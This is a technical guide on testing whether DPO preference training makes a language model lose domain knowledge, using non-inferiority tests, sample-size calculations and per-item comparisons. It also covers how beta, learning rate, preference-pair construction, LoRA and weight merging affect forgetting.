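An ordinary significance test calculates how likely results at least this extreme would be if training had made no difference. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts one such test, McNemar's, to detect damage to language models. McNemar's test uses only the questions that one model answers correctly and the other doesn't, of which there are 105 here. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of at least 60 losses would be about 9%. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the team could truthfully report "no significant drop".

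A team that finds no significant drop can't conclude that the model kept its knowledge. Halsey (2025) explains to biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence* that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. A weak test also makes a finding of "no significant drop" more likely. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, and the same share of changed answers, McNemar's test would miss a real 5-point fall more than half the time.

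### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the model has got worse by at least the margin. Drug companies use such tests to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an existing one, and the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how the American drug regulator wants them done. If $\delta$ is the true change in accuracy and $M$ the non-inferiority margin, the two hypotheses are

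$$H_0:\ \delta\le -M\qquad\qquad H_1:\ \delta>-M$$

The team may claim preservation only if its results rule out $H_0$. A small, noisy test will usually fail to rule it out, so careless testing does not help the team make that claim.

Let $b$ be the number of questions that went from right to wrong, $c$ the number that went from wrong to right, and $N$ the total. The estimated change and its standard error, the typical size of the error from having asked these particular questions, are

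$$\hat\delta=\frac{c-b}{N},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{b+c}{N}-\hat\delta^{\,2}\right)}$$

In the example,

$$\hat\delta=\frac{45-60}{1000}=-0.015,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.105-0.000225}{1000}}\approx 0.0102$$

The change is −1.5 points with a standard error of about 1.02, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about −3.5 to +0.5. This interval includes both zero and losses larger than 2 points, so the test hasn't shown either a loss or preservation within 2 points.

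The FDA's usual criterion uses the unfavourable end of the 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of passing a treatment that is worse by exactly the margin. Other researchers allow a 5% chance, which replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 1.645. The lower end in the example would then be −3.2, still far below what the team needs.

These formulas depend on asking both models the same questions. If the team treated the two scores as separate samples, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and the team would need about four times as many questions for the same precision. Medical researchers use the same kind of pairing. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which each stroke patient has both a video ward round and one in person on the same day. It compares several ways of calculating the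 interval, including Tango's, which matches a standard non-inferiority test by Nam. With a margin of zero, Nam's test reduces to McNemar's. The paper favours its own method, which can also use patients with only one recorded result.

A passed test still means little if its questions couldn't have detected a loss. The FDA calls this ability to detect a difference "assay sensitivity", and notes that researchers have to infer it from earlier trials when a drug trial has no placebo group. Developers can check it directly by running the test on the throwaway model they overtrained on purpose.

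### How many questions it takes

A team can work out before training how large a test it needs. Let $p$ be the share of questions whose result changes in either direction. To have an 80% chance of showing preservation, it needs about

$$N=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{0.8})^2\,(p-\delta^2)}{(M+\delta)^2}$$

questions, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false claim and the $z$ values come from the normal distribution: 1.645 for a 5% risk, 1.96 for 2.5%, and 0.84 for the 80% chance of success. If the true change is zero, $M$ is 2 points and 10.5% of answers change, this gives

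$$N=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 0.105}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}620$$

| True change | Accepted risk of a false claim | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1,620 |
| 0 | 2.5% | 2,060 |
| −1.0 | 5% | 6,490 |
| −1.5 | 5% | 25,900 |

With 1,000 questions, the team had only about a 62% chance of ruling out a loss as large as the margin at the 5% level, even if DPO had done no harm. If the true change is −1.5 points, the loss is so close to the margin that pharmacists could not realistically write enough questions to tell the two apart.

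A team has to estimate the share $p$ from a trial run, and some of it is unrelated to training. Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on about 25,000 questions, always taking the most probable token, and 1.3% of the results changed because of rounding errors in the hardware. Switching hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. Many more will change when a model samples its answers at random. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. A team can reduce the first kind by asking each question several times and averaging, which takes more computing time but no more of the pharmacist's time.

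We can also shorten the test by dropping questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. Kübler and colleagues asked the model each of 12,032 questions ten times and found 5,604 of these. Dropping them has very little effect on McNemar's test, but a non-inferiority test then needs a wider margin, because the same number of lost answers is a larger share of a shorter test. If half the questions are dropped, a margin of 2 points becomes 4 points.

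Related questions make the interval too narrow if the team treats them as independent. Suppose the 1,000 questions are really four questions about each of 250 drugs, and a model that forgets one fact about a drug tends to forget others. With groups of $m$ questions whose changes have correlation $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

A correlation of 0.2 raises it from 1.02 to 1.29 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and grouped questions, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies them.

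### Losses that averages hide

The 1.5-point fall was the net result of 60 losses and 45 gains. If there had been 60 of each, accuracy would have stayed the same, but a pharmacist who relied on one of the 60 lost answers would still be worse off. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on a small set of medical exam questions and tested on four other tasks. The model lost 3.56% of the answers and gained 3.61%, for a net gain of 0.05 points.

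Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count losses and gains separately. They also try to remove changes due to guessing. If a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options, and scores $a_0$ before training, then a share $(1-a_0)/(k-1)$ of its answers were right by luck. They multiply that by the share of wrong answers after training, $1-a_1$, and subtract the result from the share of lost answers $F$:

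$$F_{\text{true}}=F-\frac{(1-a_0)(1-a_1)}{k-1}$$

The correction for gains subtracts the same amount, and neither result may fall below zero. If the invented pharmacology questions had four options, the correction would be 2.8 points. Losses would drop from 6.0% to 3.2% and gains from 4.5% to 1.7%, but the net change would stay at −1.5 points.

The correction is rough because it treats a question the model guessed correctly as no more likely than any other to go wrong next time. The model doesn't know the answer, so a fresh guess would be wrong three times in four. An unchanged model would then lose 7.0% of its answers through guessing alone, more than the 6.0% the team observed. But real models often repeat their guesses, particularly when the software always picks the most probable token, so neither estimate is reliable. Testing the starting model twice and counting the answers that change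 gives a better baseline.

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models before and after various kinds of training, on 12 benchmarks divided into nearly 100 subfields. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate losses, greatest in culture and general knowledge, and substantial gains in mathematics. Larger models generally lost less. Some models trained on code seemed to forget a great deal, but part of that apparent loss came from their answering with the number in an option instead of its letter. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of DPO, so the study is more useful for its method than as evidence about whether DPO preserves knowledge.

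Asking each question many times shows which individual changes are real. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. GPT-5.5 scored 2.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on graduate-level knowledge, but it was reliably worse, by at least 20 percentage points, on 5.0% of those questions. When they shuffled the model labels on the answers, their method almost never found such changes.

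Averages over several fields can hide even more. If accuracy falls by 10 points in one of MMLU's 57 subjects and stays the same in the others, the subject average moves by

$$\frac{10}{57}\approx 0.18\text{ points}$$

Papers on preference training often measure retained ability only as an average over several tests. For example, *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), which compares DPO with a new method, reports only the average accuracy over ten general tests, of which MMLU is just one.

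Publishing every subject score would help, but MMLU has too few questions per subject to show much about any one of them. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analysed 13,232 of its questions from 56 subjects, or about 236 per subject. If 10.5% of results change, the 95% interval for the change in a typical subject's score is about ±4 points. Even if DPO had not changed the model's underlying accuracy in a subject, a team could rule out a loss of more than 2 points only about a quarter of the time.

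A model's accuracy can rise in one field and fall in another. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared successive versions of small Llama and Qwen models on 2,000 questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, with ten answers to each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points above Llama 3 overall, but it got reliably worse on more physics questions than it reliably improved on. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points above Qwen 2.5 overall but did worse in law. The Qwen result is less certain, because chance could have produced its total number of losses. Cacioli also found that asking each question only once missed 179 of the 425 questions on which Llama had reliably changed.

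Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in DPO itself. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one kind of preference and then another, using four datasets and both orders, to see how much of the first survived. For each held-out pair from the first kind, they measured how much more probable, per token, the chosen answer was under the model than the rejected one. When coherence training came before verbosity training, the average rose by only 0.004 in the second stage, but the measure fell in 57% of the pairs.

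In another run, the model learned helpfulness and then harmlessness. Its average reward margin on the helpfulness pairs (beta times the preference margin) nearly doubled during the harmlessness stage, from 0.62 to 1.23, but the share of pairs where it favoured the chosen answer more strongly than the original model fell from 67% to 57%. A minority of pairs with very large gains can produce that combination. The study used one model and one seed per run, and it measured preferences rather than facts. Still, it is direct evidence that an average can stay level or rise during DPO while many of the individual items get worse.

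### Testing many fields

A team that reacts to this by testing 20 fields separately runs into the opposite problem. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

Holm's method brings the chance of any false alarm back to 5%. The team sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The largest apparent loss then has to be about 1.7 times as big as before to count. Where a missed loss could hurt a patient, a team might accept more false alarms and instead limit the expected share of alarms that are false, as Xu and Wu did for individual questions.

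Kübler and colleagues offer two ways to combine results across fields. Their pooled test adds up the losses and gains from every field, and works best when all fields decline a little. Their "max drop" test takes the field with the strongest evidence of a loss and uses simulation to estimate how often chance would produce evidence that strong in at least one field. It is better at detecting a large decline in a single field, which is the outcome this team fears most.

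If the team wants to claim that the model kept its knowledge in pharmacology, contract law and organic chemistry, it does not need to correct for multiple tests. All three fields have to pass, so adding fields only makes a false claim harder to make. But if each test has an 80% chance of passing when DPO has done no harm, and the tests are independent, all three will pass only 51% of the time, and 20 fields would all pass about 1% of the time. To raise the chance that all three pass back to 80%, the team needs about 2,540 questions in each field. If it instead plans to claim preservation only in whichever fields pass, it does need a correction, because with enough fields one may pass by luck.

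The most practical approach may be to look for possible losses first, then test them with new questions. Kaplan (2026) did this for behaviour rather than knowledge in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the overall score didn't change after fine-tuning on harmful advice, but two of the traits seemed to shift. Kaplan wrote new questions for those two and reported results only from the new questions. Likewise, a team that finds a suspicious drop in one of 20 fields can have an expert write new questions for that field.

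The team should record its comparisons in advance, along with the margin, and say which analyses it added later. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) does this for most of its comparisons. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) label each main claim by how far they had planned the analysis before seeing the data.

### Variation between training runs

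The interval from −3.5 to +0.5 is the right one for deciding whether to release the trained model it was measured on, but it doesn't show how the same recipe would perform with a different seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a 1,000-question test where the choice of questions alone gave an error of about 3.4 points either way, and found that variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.2 over five seeds on its least stable language task, or a standard deviation of more than 4 points.

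Suppose the team's five narrow DPO runs change pharmacology accuracy by −1.5, −0.2, −2.6, +0.4 and −1.1 points. The average change is −1.0 points, with a standard deviation of 1.16. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 0.52. With only five runs, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average instead of 1.96, from −2.4 to +0.4. This interval includes zero, so the five runs don't establish whether the recipe lowers accuracy.

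That interval treats the 1,000 questions as fixed. To generalise to other pharmacology questions as well, the team has to combine both sources of error, approximately by

$$\mathrm{SE}^2\approx\frac{\sigma_q^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the spread of the average change across questions, $\sigma_s$ is the spread between training runs and $S$ is the number of runs. Adding questions shrinks only the first term. A team with one run and 100,000 questions would know a great deal about one model and very little about its recipe.

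Comparing a DPO run with a control run requires a test of the difference between their losses. Suppose narrow DPO loses 2.4 points and shuffled DPO loses 1.1, each with a standard error of 0.9. The difference is 1.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 if the errors are independent, so chance could easily account for it, even though the first loss is significant and the second isn't. These results therefore don't establish that the content of the preferences caused the larger loss. Comparisons between two values of beta need the same test.

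### Wording the verdict

Medical journals label such results using a scheme from CONSORT, a group that sets reporting standards, but the scheme can fail to flag a significant loss. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority Trials* (Aberegg, Hersh and Samore, 2017) applied it to 182 comparisons from leading journals. In 18 of them the new treatment was significantly worse than the old one, yet the scheme labelled it "noninferior" in 3 cases and "inconclusive" in 15. In one trial, antibiotics for appendicitis failed 27 percentage points more often than surgery. The result was still labelled "inconclusive" because the confidence interval began at about 21 points, below the noninferiority margin of 24.

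A verdict on a model should therefore include how its interval compares with both zero and the margin. The table uses invented 95% intervals and a margin of 2 points.

| Interval for the change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −1.2 to +0.8 | Preserved within the margin |
| −1.7 to −0.3 | Preserved within the margin, with a small loss |
| −3.5 to +0.5 | Undecided |
| −3.4 to −0.6 | Lost, but possibly by less than the margin |
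| −5.0 to −2.4 | Lost, by more than the margin |

For its first model, the team could write: "Accuracy on 1,000 pharmacology questions fell from 72.0% to 70.5%. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 0.5. We have not shown that the model lost knowledge, but we have not ruled out a loss of 2 points or more." This is less welcome than "no significant drop", but a hospital can use it to decide what to do.

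Any claim that knowledge was "preserved" should state the margin used. *NOLLI* (2026), a study of puzzles in English and Korean, calls four models' scores in the two languages statistically distinguishable but practically equivalent, which is fair under its margin of 10 points. But the differences it found, of up to 4.8 points, would be far too large for a model that checks drug doses. If the team also reports the smallest margin its data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, readers with stricter needs can judge for themselves. For the invented pharmacology result, that margin is 3.2 points at the 5% level, though the team can't adopt it after seeing the result and declare success.

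After an undecided result, the team should fix the size of a second test beforehand and judge it on new questions alone. If the team instead keeps adding questions until the interval clears the threshold, each extra check raises the chance that it clears by luck. If the team can't run a second test, the result stays undecided, and whether to release the model depends on who would be harmed by a 3-point loss.

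## Training choices that change how much is lost

If the team finds that DPO made the model lose some pharmacology knowledge, or can't rule that out, it can train again with a different beta, learning rate, set of preference pairs or training method. Many of these changes protect knowledge partly by making the model learn less, so the team has to check how much the behaviour changed as well as how much knowledge the model lost.

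### Beta

The textbook rule that a higher beta is safer comes from the RLHF objective. The best model under that objective, $\pi^*$, must do at least as well as the reference model, which pays no KL penalty. If $\Delta r$ is the average reward that $\pi^*$ gains over the reference model, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

*Style-Debiased DPO* uses this bound to argue that preference training can change how a model accesses its stored knowledge while roughly preserving the knowledge itself. But the bound covers only the training prompts, and a long run can push the model well past $\pi^*$.

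Won, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, a university course project, report results that fit the rule. They trained Mistral-7B-v0.3 on a public set of chat preferences after SFT. The table shows each model after one pass. The loss is the average relative drop across eight benchmarks. Gains count as zero, which makes the loss look worse than an ordinary average would. Arena-Hard tests chat quality, with a language model as judge.

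| Beta | Loss on eight benchmarks | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14.6% | 23.8% |
| 0.1 | 19.3% | 26.8% |
| 0.05 | 22.6% | 27.4% |
| 0.02 | 23.3% | 27.2% |

Other work also finds that a higher beta limits what the model learns. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested online DPO, in which the model writes the answers for its own preference pairs during training. With beta at 0.1, the model's quality rating peaked at 357 and its smoothed KL divergence from the reference model was 0.061. With beta at 0.002, the rating peaked at 1,122 and the divergence was 0.887. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports weaker alignment with beta between 0.1 and 5 than at 0.05. In *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2025), a higher beta made training more stable and often allowed a larger learning rate, but it may have lowered the best accuracy the model could reach.

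A high beta can still be the better choice when the preference labels are unreliable. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own answers to make the preference pairs. After DPO, it solved 5.06% of test problems with beta at 0.1 and 13.56% with the best settings, which included a beta of 5. SFT did better than both. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that confident false answers became more common as beta fell.

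In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) challenges the idea that a model's behaviour changes smoothly with beta. Pollanen trained three pretrained 7-billion-parameter models, from the Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 families, at 13 values of beta between 0.0005 and 0.1. Each run lasted 200 steps with four pairs per step. Pollanen then used 14 short questions to test logic, arithmetic, formatting, flattery and negation, comparing the log-probability per token of a right and a wrong answer.

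Mistral's average logic score was above zero, meaning the model favoured the right answers, only at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. It was below zero at every other value, including 0.009. Near these boundaries, a different seed could reverse the sign. Qwen changed smoothly over the same range.

In Llama, the final preference margin and the logic score had a correlation of −0.91 across the 13 runs, so anyone who picked the run with the largest margin would have picked one of the worst at logic. But Pollanen describes Llama's logic scores as nearly flat, and they stayed negative. A correlation measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how far they move. The logic score is also based on only three questions.

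Pollanen then tested whether damage from a higher beta persists after beta is lowered. One set of Mistral models trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.01, and another trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 in the first set and −0.12 in the second. Lowering beta did not undo the damage, but the second set also trained for twice as long, which could explain the lower score. A third set trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would have tested this.

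Pollanen treats a higher beta as stronger pressure on the model, the reverse of the textbook reading. The loss has both effects, because a higher beta makes each pair push the model harder at first but stop sooner. The harder push might matter more in a run of 200 steps, but that can't be the full explanation because the AdamW optimiser rescales the gradient, which cancels much of the difference in strength.

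The sweep shows that a beta value that worked in one run may not work in the next, and that the preference margin is a poor guide to choosing one. All 13 values tested were 0.1 or lower, so the sweep doesn't show the effect of raising beta from 0.1 to 0.3.

Beta values also aren't comparable between versions of the loss. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model family from the Swiss AI Initiative, uses a beta of 25 for its length-normalised DPO. That loss averages over tokens, as Thomson's did, so for 250-token answers a beta of 25 acts like a beta of 0.1 in the standard loss.

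### Learning rate

If the learning rate is constant, the distance the weights can move grows roughly with the rate times the number of steps, so halving the rate, halving the data and stopping halfway have similar effects.

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara measured what this does to stored knowledge. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles and stories, until it could answer 56.2% of multiple-choice questions about them from memory. They then ran standard DPO on roughly 52,600 preference pairs about the same texts.

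| Learning rate | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.0% | 54.6% |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.5% | 56.3% |

At the highest learning rate, the model ended 9 points below where it started. At a quarter of that rate, it lost nothing but hardly gained anything. Each row comes from one seed. The result shows that DPO at an ordinary learning rate can make a model much worse at answering from memory. The preference pairs concerned the texts in the test, so this wasn't a loss of unrelated knowledge.

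A learning rate that suits one model can damage another. *Apertus 1.5* describes 60 DPO runs on an 8-billion-parameter model after SFT. In the ten runs with the best average scores, MMLU rose from 58.9 to between 61.0 and 62.6, but all ten lost 5 to 22 points on ToxiGen, a test involving toxic statements. The developers later tried the best online DPO settings from their 8-billion-parameter model on a 70-billion-parameter one.

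| 70-billion-parameter model | Before | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶, beta 0.1 | Rate 2 × 10⁻⁶, beta 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 54.2 | 60.3 | 58.0 |
| Coding | 60.5 | 44.3 | 60.0 |
| Mathematics | 27.2 | 20.7 | 28.7 |
| Average of all tests | 46.3 | 47.6 | 49.1 |
| Tokens per answer | 280 | 160 | 246 |

With the first setting, the model lost 16 points in coding, although its overall average rose. Shorter answers may explain part of the loss. The developers changed the learning rate and beta together, so the table can't show which change prevented the loss.

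Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, studied this problem systematically in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The best learning rate generally fell as models grew, but the ranking of settings could change sharply between neighbouring sizes, and settings didn't carry over to another preference dataset. With the worst settings, the 4-billion-parameter model was rated below the SFT model it started from.

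They also found that low loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to good settings. On a scale where 0 is the best setting and 1 the worst, the setting with the lowest held-out loss averaged 0.53. A lower learning rate wasn't always better for ability. At 4 billion parameters, models scored best on tests of science, mathematics, common sense and instruction-following with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, but best on chat tests with 4 × 10⁻⁷. These models had just been through SFT, so the result may not hold for a finished Instruct model.

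The learning rate also complicates the claim that DPO causes less forgetting than SFT. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller rate removed much of SFT's damage to general ability while the model learned its new field about equally well. Developers often run SFT at a much higher rate than DPO. Mahadik and colleagues, for instance, used 3 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the DPO settings that all their models shared. When a study compares the two methods at such different rates, the difference in forgetting may come mostly from the learning rates.

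This objection is weaker against the matched comparison by Thede and colleagues, where DPO caused far less forgetting than SFT at the same learning rate. That rate was about 10⁻⁶, which is already low. Still, a fair comparison would give each method its own best learning rate.

### The preference pairs

Many developers mix general preference pairs into a narrow dataset, a technique called replay, hoping that training on varied prompts will protect the model's other abilities. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, replay made up half of the preference data. The average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.008 during DPO, compared with 0.063 during the earlier training on synthetic text. These figures appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make the drop during DPO 0.8 points out of 100. The experiment had no run without replay, so nobody knows how much of the stability came from it.

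Thede and colleagues tested the effect of general data by swapping it for the legal data, as described earlier, and by removing it from the legal mixture. They found no consistent pattern in either test. General pairs are easy to add, but these results give the team little reason to count on them to protect pharmacology knowledge.

A more specific danger is that the rejected answers may be correct. Yamamoto and Kawahara used reference answers as the chosen ones and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. In the experiment on the 265 texts, standard DPO lowered the probability of the rejected answers, even though about two-thirds of them were factually right and differed from the reference answers only in length, wording or format.

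Their remedy is to have a second model check each rejected answer. If it is wrong, the pair stays as it is. If it is right, the method swaps the two answers and gives the pair a different weight:

$$c\,[-\log\sigma(\beta m)]+(1-c)\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,[-\log\sigma(-\beta m)]$$

Here $m$ is the preference margin, $c$ is 1 if the rejected answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. Suppose 100 of 300 rejected answers are wrong. The 100 ordinary pairs push the model towards the style of the reference answers, while the 200 swapped pairs, each with half the weight, push it away. The two effects on style cancel at the start of training, leaving mainly the difference in facts.

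Yamamoto and Kawahara also tested the method on facts that change over time, asking for both the old fact and the new one. Accuracy was 88.5% before preference training, 73.8% after standard DPO and 98.2% after their method. Two other models showed the same pattern. The main experiment used one seed. The full method also included a penalty for lowering the probability of rejected answers that were correct.

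The invented team could have the same problem if it used the model's own replies as rejected answers and had a stronger model write the chosen ones. Every pair would then reward the stronger model's style, and some would penalise correct facts. Before training, the team can have a judge count how many rejected answers contain the error the pair is meant to correct.

Sampling both answers from the model being trained avoids some of this, because the two answers then share a style. They should also be about equally probable under the reference model, which would avoid the extreme reference margins that caused most of the damage in Kim and colleagues' harmlessness experiment. This reasoning is plausible, but there is little direct evidence about DPO. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments with a model's own answers used reinforcement learning, not DPO.

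*Apertus 1.5* compares offline DPO, using preference pairs from 24 other models, with online DPO, using pairs from the model itself. Both started from a 70-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The average knowledge score rose from 59.4 to 61.7 with online DPO and fell to 56.4 with offline DPO. Offline DPO still had the higher overall average, 56.1 against 55.5. It also doubled the length of the answers.

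The two versions used different losses, learning rates and values of beta, so the source of the answers may not explain the gap. In an 8-billion-parameter model, both versions raised MMLU from 63.8 to 68.3, but the online version did worse on a set of graduate-level science questions. Online DPO also takes more work, because the model has to generate new answers during training and a judge has to score them.

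### Changes to the loss or the update

Several groups have modified DPO to reduce forgetting. The most direct way to counter likelihood displacement is to add a term that keeps the chosen answers probable. Pal and colleagues' version, DPO-Positive, replaces the preference margin $m$ in the loss with

$$m-\lambda\max\bigl(0,\,-\Delta(y_w)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term is zero unless the chosen answer has become less probable than it was under the reference model.

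Yang and colleagues' method, RoPO, restricts how the weights can change. Each weight matrix consists of vectors, one per neuron. RoPO rotates all the vectors in a matrix together, which preserves the angles between them, and lets their lengths change. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that these angles encode much of the model's knowledge. RoPO trains 0.015% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

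They compared both methods with several others in two experiments on Llama-3-8B. The first two columns come from the experiment on eight commonsense tests described earlier. In the other experiment, they trained the model on mathematics and tested it on school science (ARC) and everyday situations (HellaSwag).

| Method | Chat win rate | Eight earlier tests | GSM8K | ARC | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
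| Before preference training | 3.4 | 85.0 | 75.1 | 58.9 | 81.3 |
| DPO | 11.6 | 83.8 | 77.3 | 57.2 | 81.0 |
| DPO-Positive | 9.4 | 81.4 | 76.9 | 57.6 | 80.9 |
| IPO | 7.6 | 85.1 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 81.1 |
| Low-rank DPO | 9.4 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 58.2 | 81.1 |
| RoPO | 13.7 | 85.4 | 77.3 | 58.7 | 81.3 |

(In the first two columns, the top row shows the model before its general SFT as well.)

Models trained with IPO or low-rank DPO kept more of their earlier skills than those trained with standard DPO, but learned less about chat. In the first experiment, DPO-Positive was worse than standard DPO on both retention and chat. RoPO was best or tied for best on nearly every measure, but its retention score was at most half a point higher than that of low-rank DPO. Much of its protection may therefore come from training so few parameters rather than from preserving the angles. None of these tests covers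 a professional field.

Won and colleagues changed the direction of each training step instead. Let $g_w$ be the direction that makes the chosen answers more probable and $g_l$ the one that makes the rejected answers more probable. Their method, orthogonal gradient descent, moves the weights along

$$g_w-\frac{\max(0,\,g_w\cdot g_l)}{\lVert g_l\rVert^2}\,g_l$$

Won and colleagues' method removes any part of the training step that would also make the rejected answers more likely. In the experiment with four values of beta, they measured a loss of 0.2% with their method and 19.3% with DPO at a beta of 0.1. The Arena-Hard scores were nearly the same, at 26.0 for their method and 26.8 for DPO. On a second dataset, their method's loss was 2.6%, but its win rate was 27.1%, compared with 32.6% for the best DPO model.

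That reduction is striking and needs replication. When the two directions conflict, the method becomes plain SFT on the chosen answers, which did more damage than DPO in the studies by Thede, Geng and their colleagues. Won and colleagues also warn that the model may forget knowledge that the chosen answers don't cover, which is the invented team's problem. Storing two sets of gradients also takes extra memory.

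Base-anchored preference optimization is meant to keep training from making the starting model's own answers much less probable. These answers cover more of the model's old behaviour than the chosen answers do, but only on the training prompts.

A team can also combine SFT with DPO. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, propose choosing at random before each step whether to train on the DPO loss or the SFT loss. On average, the model then minimises

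$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the chance of a DPO step. They prove that for some datasets, training on one loss and then the other leaves a gap from the best compromise that more training doesn't close. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, their joint methods beat sequential training by up to 3% on MMLU. However, the sequential method they analyse runs DPO first and SFT second, so it says more about what SFT does to preferences than about what DPO does to knowledge. The invented team could use the SFT steps to rehearse pharmacology, law and chemistry, with questions kept separate from the test. No one seems to have tested whether that protects a whole field.

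### Low-rank training and merging

Low-rank training, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, the new weights are

$$W'=W+BA$$

where $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns. With the rank $r$ at 8, the team trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The correction can still alter every entry of $W$, so a small number of trained weights doesn't guarantee a small effect.

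Merging takes place after training. In its simplest form, it moves the model only part of the way from its old weights to its new ones:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{start}}+a\,(\theta_{\text{DPO}}-\theta_{\text{start}})$$

With $a$ at 0.5, the model keeps half of every change. Thede and colleagues tested LoRA and a more selective form of merging on medium-sized models trained on legal data. A higher LoRA rank, or more weight on the trained model, improved legal performance but increased forgetting. Lower settings reduced both, so neither technique improved legal performance without more forgetting.

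Those main tests used SFT models. Low-rank DPO shows the same trade-off in the table above, retaining 1.2 points more than standard DPO but gaining 2.2 points less in chat. Merging lets the team test several values of $a$ without retraining. The team should measure behaviour at each value, because halving the change in weights may not halve the change in behaviour.

### A default recipe

No study has tuned DPO for narrow pairs and distant professional fields, so this is only a starting point for a model of about 8 billion parameters:

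1. **Clean the pairs.** Have the same models write the chosen and rejected answers, keep their lengths similar, and check that each rejected answer really is worse. Drop pairs with extreme reference margins, as BALIGN does.
2. **Add an equal number of varied pairs.** With the invented team's 5,000 narrow pairs, that makes 10,000. Check the new pairs for unwanted preferences too.
3. **Start gently.** Use the standard loss with beta at 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 32 pairs per step and one pass, which takes about 310 steps. This is a short run, so if behaviour barely changes, add a second pass or double the rate.
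4. **Try a few neighbouring settings.** Mahadik and colleagues found that the first 20–30% of a run already gives useful information about how settings will rank, so the team can stop the weakest runs early.
5. **Keep the earliest checkpoint that reaches the behaviour target.** Train the chosen settings with several seeds, then run the domain tests.
6. **If a field still loses too much, lower the learning rate first.** Then try merging or low-rank training, which needs its own search for a learning rate. The modified losses have less evidence behind them and take more work.

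These signs suggest that the recipe is failing:

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| The preference margin keeps growing while domain scores fall | Go back to an earlier checkpoint or lower the learning rate |
| Answers become much shorter or longer | Read them, and check coding, mathematics and format before blaming lost knowledge |
| The chosen answers become much less probable | Look for pairs whose two answers are too similar, then consider a likelihood term |
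| The overall average rises but one field falls | Judge the run by that field |
| Seeds differ by more than the non-inferiority margin | Change the settings instead of keeping the luckiest seed |
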